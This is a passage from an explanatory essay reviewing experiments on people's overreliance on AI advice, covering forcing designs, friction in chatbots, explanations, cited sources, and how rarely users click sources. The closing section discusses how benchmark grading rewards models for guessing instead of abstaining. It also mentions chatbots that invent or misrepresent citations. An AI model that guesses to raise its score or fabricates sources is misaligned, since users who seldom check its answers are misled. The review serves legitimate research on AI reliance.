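Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right one to remove about 10% of the time and the best swap about 1% of the time. A simulated AI recognised the main carbohydrate source in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

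Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour for four substitutes. One version of this plain design also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs were *on demand*, where people had to click to see the suggestion; *update*, where they answered alone and could then change their answer; and *wait*, where they saw a message for 30 seconds saying the AI was processing the image. Each person tried two designs. The researchers recruited 260 people online and kept 199, mainly removing those who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate.

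| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong about the source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about the carbohydrate source, forcing people to think cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people without AI found the source in 49% of those meals, so the bad advice still lowered accuracy a lot. On the complete swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it's unclear from this experiment which one works best.

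Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to performance. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-point gain there should have added almost 5 points to the overall figure for finding the carbohydrate source, but that figure rose by only 1 point. People in the forcing designs must have done worse when the AI was right, finding the source in roughly 67% of those meals instead of 72%. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, and Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of it. But it suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of both bad advice and good advice, which was three times as common.

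A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes. If waiting works about as well as the average design that makes people think first, it would yield one more correct identification, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The wait would make sense only where accepting the AI's mistakes does much more harm than rejecting its good advice.

Forcing also made the system seem more complex. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity, against 2.64 for the plain ones, although they did not find the task harder. Average trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system often fell from 3.78 to 3.62, but neither drop was statistically significant. There was stronger evidence of a conflict between user ratings and performance in the correlations, where people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong. Liking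 it may not have caused the errors, since people who don't notice an AI's mistakes have less reason to dislike it. Either way, a company that chose its interface by user ratings would risk choosing one that helps people catch fewer errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants with high and low *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the groups, but the evidence for this is thin because they tested each group separately instead of testing whether one gained more than the other. Both groups improved significantly at finding the carbohydrate source, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

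People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing on the complete swap, but forcing also lowered their trust from 3.89 to 3.56. Among people who enjoy it less, trust stayed at 3.93. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that this second group might accept, and benefit from, stricter forcing.

### When time is short

The meal planners had no deadline, but in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point and an acceptable second-best scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer before seeing it.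 Some also had countdown timers on the screen.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after answering. With timers, people who saw the advice first followed 59% of the bad recommendations, compared with 44% for those who answered first. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve the score.

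At those speeds, a person finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores roughly 22 points when advice comes first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points when answering first. Showing advice first therefore gets more done despite producing more overreliance. Part of the reason is that Swaroop and colleagues count following second-best advice as overreliance, and doing so lost only half a point in this game. Total points would be a poor guide to which design is better in settings where one wrong prescription could kill someone.

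In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with a timer, they kept up the faster pace after it was switched off.

### When the step goes away

People who have to write their own answer before seeing the AI's on some tasks may rely on the AI more when they no longer have to. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied this with 34 people at the researchers' own company. Each person answered eight questions on topics such as parental leave and travel, using a company document and an AI-drafted reply. Half the drafts contained *hallucinations*, plausible statements that the document didn't support. One group had to write their own reply before seeing the draft, another had to read the document first, and a third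 saw the document with the passages most similar to the draft highlighted. These measures applied to only half of each group's tasks.

On tasks without the step, people who had to answer first on other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues think people who find the step tiring compensate by relying more on the AI when the step is absent. One participant said "it's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch".

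This is weak evidence that forcing backfires. The comparison had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it compared two small groups rather than the same people before and after. It also counted use of both good and bad AI drafts, so more use does not necessarily mean more overreliance.

The forcing steps did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations either, but there was little room for improvement. Participants used the AI's text in only 13% of tasks when it contained a hallucination, compared with 92% when it was sound. The drafts came from Flan-T5, a much weaker model than today's assistants, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

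The mistakes people did make show that answering first offers limited protection. One participant wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's invented answer and submitted a version of it. Another copied the AI's false statement that employees could book a personal hotel stay on the company credit card, then added the correct rule, which was to use their own card. A multiple-choice experiment could not record an answer that combines a false statement with the correct rule.

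### Friction in chatbots and writing tools

Reviewing a long document takes more than accepting or rejecting one suggestion, so designers have tried asking reviewers questions about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the drafts. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

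Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively without adding to mental load. People who answered it accepted flawed drafts least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, who accepted them most often. Neither question significantly reduced overreliance compared with clicking "Proceed". Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful, so here too their opinion was a poor guide to whether a design worked.

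Their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, disagrees with the raw figures in two ways. It estimates that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly, although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. It also estimates that people did better on the flawed drafts, when in the raw figures they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded right judgments as wrong ones, and the model would then support their conclusion. As published, the results don't establish that either question is better than none.

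Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built friction into every exchange with a chatbot. They had 24 people write short answers of 50 to 80 words with six of these designs, with an ordinary chatbot, and alone. After each answer, participants rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

| Design | What the user has to do | Ownership (1–5) |
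|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Uncover the reply again every 15 seconds | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply half as long | 3.92 |
| Elenchus | Respond to questions from a chatbot that gives no answers | 4.25 |
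| Writing alone | Everything | 4.71 |

Every friction design increased workload, time and ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. An answer took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 6.1 with Elenchus and about 6.6 with Think Multiplier. All six designs took longer on average than writing without a chatbot.

However, people remembered more of what they had written. On a recall test scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 for text they had written alone. User Echo, which is closest to the answer-first design in the meal experiment, added the least frustration but did not improve recall. People felt the most ownership with the designs that supplied the smallest amount of finished text, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from friction and how much from getting less help.

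Some users worked around the obstacles. One padded requests to Think Multiplier with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in to reach the required length. A third objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". With Less is More, people split their requests up and sent about six prompts per task instead of two. Chen and Gero planted no errors in the replies, so their study shows that friction can keep people involved in their writing but not that it helps them catch mistakes.

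Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried a gentler interface that shows writers how closely their text matches the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make people more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tested it.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effort at the start of a job could save effort later. The study asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day week from four source summaries. In the *Engage-to-Unlock* design, the chatbot acted as a tutor until the essay contained a position and at least one argument for it, and only then would it write text for the user. Afterwards, everyone judged without help four sound and four flawed AI-written passages about the same sources.

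People spent 28.0 minutes writing with Engage-to-Unlock, compared with 23.3 with a standard chatbot, but then took 17.4 minutes to judge the passages, compared with 22.2. The total was about 45 minutes either way. They reported more effort with Engage-to-Unlock (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) and were not significantly better at spotting flaws. When they did find a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78%, but the improvement was not significant across all the flawed passages.

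Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early gave people an understanding they could use when checking. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants who wrote without any AI also had to think for themselves, and they took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages. The time saved also depended on the second task using the same sources, which often won't be the case at work.

### Adding friction only where it is needed

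If a forcing step slows every answer but helps with only a few, it makes sense to use it selectively. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective steps for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help. A system could add these steps when the user hasn't yet thought about the task or tends to overrely on AI, when the stakes are high, or when the AI is unsure.

Engage-to-Unlock bases its delay on whether the user has done some thinking. Su and colleagues compared it with a fixed delay, giving another group the chatbot's writing feature at times copied from Engage-to-Unlock participants, regardless of what people in the fixed-delay group had written. Of the 60 people in this group who received the feature before they finished, 16 still had an empty page when it arrived. The fixed-delay group later took 2.9 minutes longer than the Engage-to-Unlock group to judge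 the passages and was about as accurate. Tying the delay to the user's own work therefore seems to save some time compared with just making people wait. The comparison isn't clean, because the fixed-delay group was recruited separately and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the feature on schedule.

The best evidence for adapting to a user's habits comes from Swaroop and colleagues, who split participants into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more often (the overreliers) scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This suggests that systems should slow down only overreliers, and only on hard questions.

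Swaroop and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not build a system that adapts. They could identify overreliers from the first ten minutes because they knew which recommendations were bad, information a real system usually lacks. Personality questionnaires were little help as a substitute, since none of the measured traits, including need for cognition, significantly predicted overreliance.

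There is less evidence for adding friction when the stakes are high, because these experiments didn't vary the stakes. The argument for it is that worse mistakes justify more checking, but as the acceptance threshold shows, someone less accurate than the AI gains nothing by overruling it, however serious the decision. Urgent decisions also leave less time to think. Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when time was short, but could impair their thinking when they had enough time.

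Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing people to think when the AI isn't highly confident, though they did not test this. Telling people the AI is unsure may not be enough. In the meal experiment, the plain design that did this worked no better than the one that didn't. The general idea of intervening selectively has some support. Swaroop and colleagues report that Noti and Chen improved predictions of re-arrest by showing the AI's advice only where it was more likely than the person to be right.

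Adding friction to only some decisions may also make people less careful with the others. Swaroop and colleagues gave some participants a random mix of immediate advice, delayed advice and no advice. When there was no time pressure, these participants followed bad immediate advice more often than participants who always received advice immediately. The effect disappeared under time pressure, when overreliance was already high.

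Making people think first about only some answers could make them less careful with the rest. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and people catch 60% of the wrong answers when they have to think first and 40% when they don't. Suppose also that if they have to think first only about the 25 least confident answers, they assume the other 75 are right and catch just 20% of the errors among them.

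| Where people have to think first | Extra steps | Wrong answers caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 |
| On every answer | 100 | 12 |
| On 25 answers that include 15 of the errors | 25 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| On 25 answers that include 5 of the errors | 25 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Selective friction achieves half the benefit of universal friction with a quarter of the steps if the AI's confidence identifies most of its errors. But if the confidence is no better than chance, the 25 answers selected for friction will contain only about 5 of the errors, and people will catch fewer mistakes than they would with no friction.

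## Do explanations and sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Designers can give people reasons for an AI's answer so that they accept it if the reasons are sound and reject it if they find a flaw. But explanations make both right and wrong answers more satisfying. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people answers from a language model with and without a paragraph of supporting detail. On a seven-point scale, the paragraph raised people's rating of how well the model justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. It also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong.

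### Early results on explanations

By 2021, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them notice its mistakes.

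Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and AIs that were about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered the law school admission (LSAT) questions from the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted important words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

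Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so the accuracy gained when it was right roughly equalled the accuracy lost when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most of its mistakes on reviews were obvious. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews, so poorly written AI explanations don't seem to be the main problem.

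### Making answers cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people will read explanations properly if it is worth the effort, without the push that Buçinca and colleagues thought they would need. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and chooses by weighing the effort of each option against its likely benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, someone who reads an argument about a difficult passage still has to read the passage to judge the argument.

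Suppose Cleo needs a minute to work out each of 100 answers herself. If checking an explanation takes 50 seconds, she would save only 17 minutes by checking them all instead, so she may be tempted to accept the answers unchecked. If it takes 10 seconds, she saves 83 minutes and can still check every answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit it had chosen. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

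In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the medium mazes but did not find one.

They then gave the same path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People accepted more wrong answers with the written path than with the highlighted one, and about as many as with no explanation. To find the mistake in the written path, they had to trace it through the maze.

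In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer rather than 1 cent. In a final experiment with 76 people, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

In one version of the task, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and it would be hard to copy in a real product. Software that can detect where a path crosses a wall has already detected that the answer is wrong, so it could just withhold the answer.

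The mazes also made checking unusually reliable because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A language model can write a smooth argument for a wrong answer with no flaw that the reader can see. Even when flaws are visible, people often miss them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

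### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

The three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggest that the same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. Two used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the smaller of these, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.

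| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. In trials where the AI was wrong and the student had first given a different answer, accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation.

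The larger puzzle experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on 6 of the 10 puzzles. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Error recovery was 16.2% with language-model explanations and 37.5% with the AI's probability for each option.

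This gap comes from a small sample: 13 corrections against 30, with only 80 chances to correct a mistake in each group (20 people with four wrong answers each). The differences in recovery across the AI-assisted groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also had different AIs, a general language model and a network trained on these puzzles, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

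The remaining experiment gave LSAT questions to 80 students in four groups of 20. The AI was again right on 6 questions out of 10.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

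People given the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, though they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. They were the only group to score above the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Their advantage in accuracy was highly significant, but the evidence that they corrected more mistakes is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a copying error.

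Vasconcelos and colleagues' account may explain the contrast. An LSAT question and the argument for an answer are both in words, so a reader can compare them directly and look for the step that doesn't follow. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, as with the written directions through the maze. The researchers themselves suggest that the shared verbal format may have helped.

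They also say they can't isolate the cause, because the experiments differed in AI model and explanation quality as well as task. The probabilities were less useful on the LSAT because the model often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so readers may have had less to check. The participants were all science and engineering students, who may be better than most people at finding flaws in an argument.

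### Explanations that persuade

People often ask an AI for help with tasks they can't do themselves, so they may not be able to check its explanation either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this situation with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who knew some science but could rarely solve such problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Some saw a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces before giving an answer, or a summary of it. Others saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model, or arguments both for and against it.

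| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results support this weakly for one-sided arguments and not at all for reasoning traces. People who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the difference from no explanation is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

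The ratings show more clearly that satisfaction and judgment can conflict. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. Yet the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer and could only make a case for it. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). The problems may have differed between the two cases, but a feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

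If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should increase reliance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a language model's prediction. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

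None of the explanations changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations slowed decisions and did not increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Explanations could make a prediction sound more or less plausible, but participants couldn't have used them to verify it in this task, because a student's study time and health don't settle whether he passed.

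### What sources add

A cited source lets the reader check something outside the AI's own account. Kim and colleagues compared explanations with sources by having 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Each set of sources contained three real, mostly accurate web pages.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
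|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation undid most of the improvement on wrong answers but led people to accept even more right ones. Which design is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, giving both would produce more correct answers than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would end up with the right answer 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone reduce overreliance the most, but accuracy would be lower because people would also reject more right answers.

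Opening a source took time and did not always help. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened at least one source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. That difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

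The amount of work a source leaves to the reader matters a good deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third a language model's explanation. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages.

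| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Someone using the explanation to check 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, would save 34 minutes compared with reading the full article, but would let through about 18 wrong answers instead of 8. Using passages would save 21 minutes and let through about 6 wrong answers, but would reject about 11 of the 70 right answers instead of 6. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy might well choose the explanation, because it was the fastest to use and its lower overall accuracy could be due to chance.

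The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that explanations do. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Passages also have limits, because they can leave out the sentence that shows an answer is incomplete. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article did somewhat better than people with passages, although the difference was not significant.

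Links can also help people judge claims based on calculations. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses data and links each claim to the steps and results behind it. In online experiments, people judged correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these links than with no explanation. Showing the chatbot's code was less effective than the links at exposing incorrect claims.

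All of this assumes that the sources are good. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots sometimes misrepresent the pages they cite or invent them. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants said that links alone made an answer seem more credible, so a false citation could do harm even if nobody opens it.

### How often people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants overall opened one for about a quarter of the answers that had sources. The share seems to be far lower outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the true figure may be somewhat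 higher.

Pew Research Center also found that users "very rarely" clicked the sources in these summaries. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, Pew's data came from 900 US adults who made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI Overview and 15% of those without one. The summaries seem to make people less likely to visit any page where they might notice a mistake, although Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that need no further reading.

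More recent reports have similar findings. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study of over 1,000 users in which Google's AI Mode sent fewer clicks to websites. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes an early check of ten websites, whose combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from ordinary web search.

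Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, cites data from the research company GWI showing that 50% of daily users of AI Overviews click on sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. These figures are much higher than the 1% figure, but they are compatible with it if GWI counted everyone who ever clicks. A daily user who reads 100 summaries and opens one source would then count among the 50%.

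Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Many searches are about trivial matters, and a reader may already know enough to judge the answer. But people don't reliably check important answers either. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answering yes-or-no questions about medical treatments visited few pages, possibly because the search results already seemed to contain the answer. They were right less often when the AI Overview was wrong.

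The low click rate also means laboratory results may overstate how much links help. When the AI was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants reached the right answer about 27% of the time with sources on the screen and 20% without. If only 1% of those shown sources had opened one, and the rest had done as well as the participants who didn't open any, the 27% would have been about 24%.

### Reasoning summaries and links in products

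According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. These summaries can make waiting less tedious and may show that the model has misunderstood the question. But they may not describe how the model reached its answer, and there is little evidence so far that they help people catch errors. Companies should therefore avoid presenting them as proof that someone has checked the answer.

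For answers that depend on a document, the evidence favours showing the relevant passage beside each claim, with a link to the full text for longer or more complicated answers. Like the highlighted path in the maze, the passage saves the reader from searching for the place where a mistake would show. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people took about 8 seconds longer per answer with passages than with an AI explanation. The extra time is justified for a legal filing but probably not for a trivia question. Passages from private files may also reveal more than the user is entitled to see.

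If users can't check the answer at all, a fluent explanation may only make them more confident in it. Also presenting the case against the answer is promising, but Palod and colleagues' experiment was too small to show that it works. To find out whether any of these designs helps, a company has to test them with answers it knows are wrong and count how often people accept those answers. It also has to check that each cited page exists and supports the claim, because hardly any of its users will.

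## What does an assistant lose by admitting doubt?

Since so few users check an answer, an assistant could prevent some errors itself by saying when it doesn't know, which is called *abstention*. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and it usually annoys the person who asked. It also lowers the model's score on most of the tests people use to compare models.

### Why grading encourages guesses

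Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It learns spelling, which follows patterns, more reliably than birthdays, which don't. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than telling them from invalid ones, so a model will produce errors wherever it can't make that distinction. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

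In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful, and they judge their progress by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with even a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score that response below an answer containing false statements. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same point about four older benchmarks. On two of them, a random guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

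This arithmetic shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not that benchmarks have made models guess. There is some evidence from training. Ravikumar cites one study in which models became 24% worse at abstaining, on average, after training in step-by-step reasoning. In another, training on school maths problems made models more likely to call software tools that didn't exist. Ravikumar argues that this kind of training rewards right final answers and never rewards declining to answer.

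### A scoring rule that allows for doubt

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 at one point.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. With *t* = 0, there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy.

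A 2026 version of the paper in *Nature* states the rule differently. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so answering still scores higher than abstaining only when *p* is above *t*. Four leading models abstained more often as the threshold *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

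The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right when it answered | 46% | 24% |
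| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

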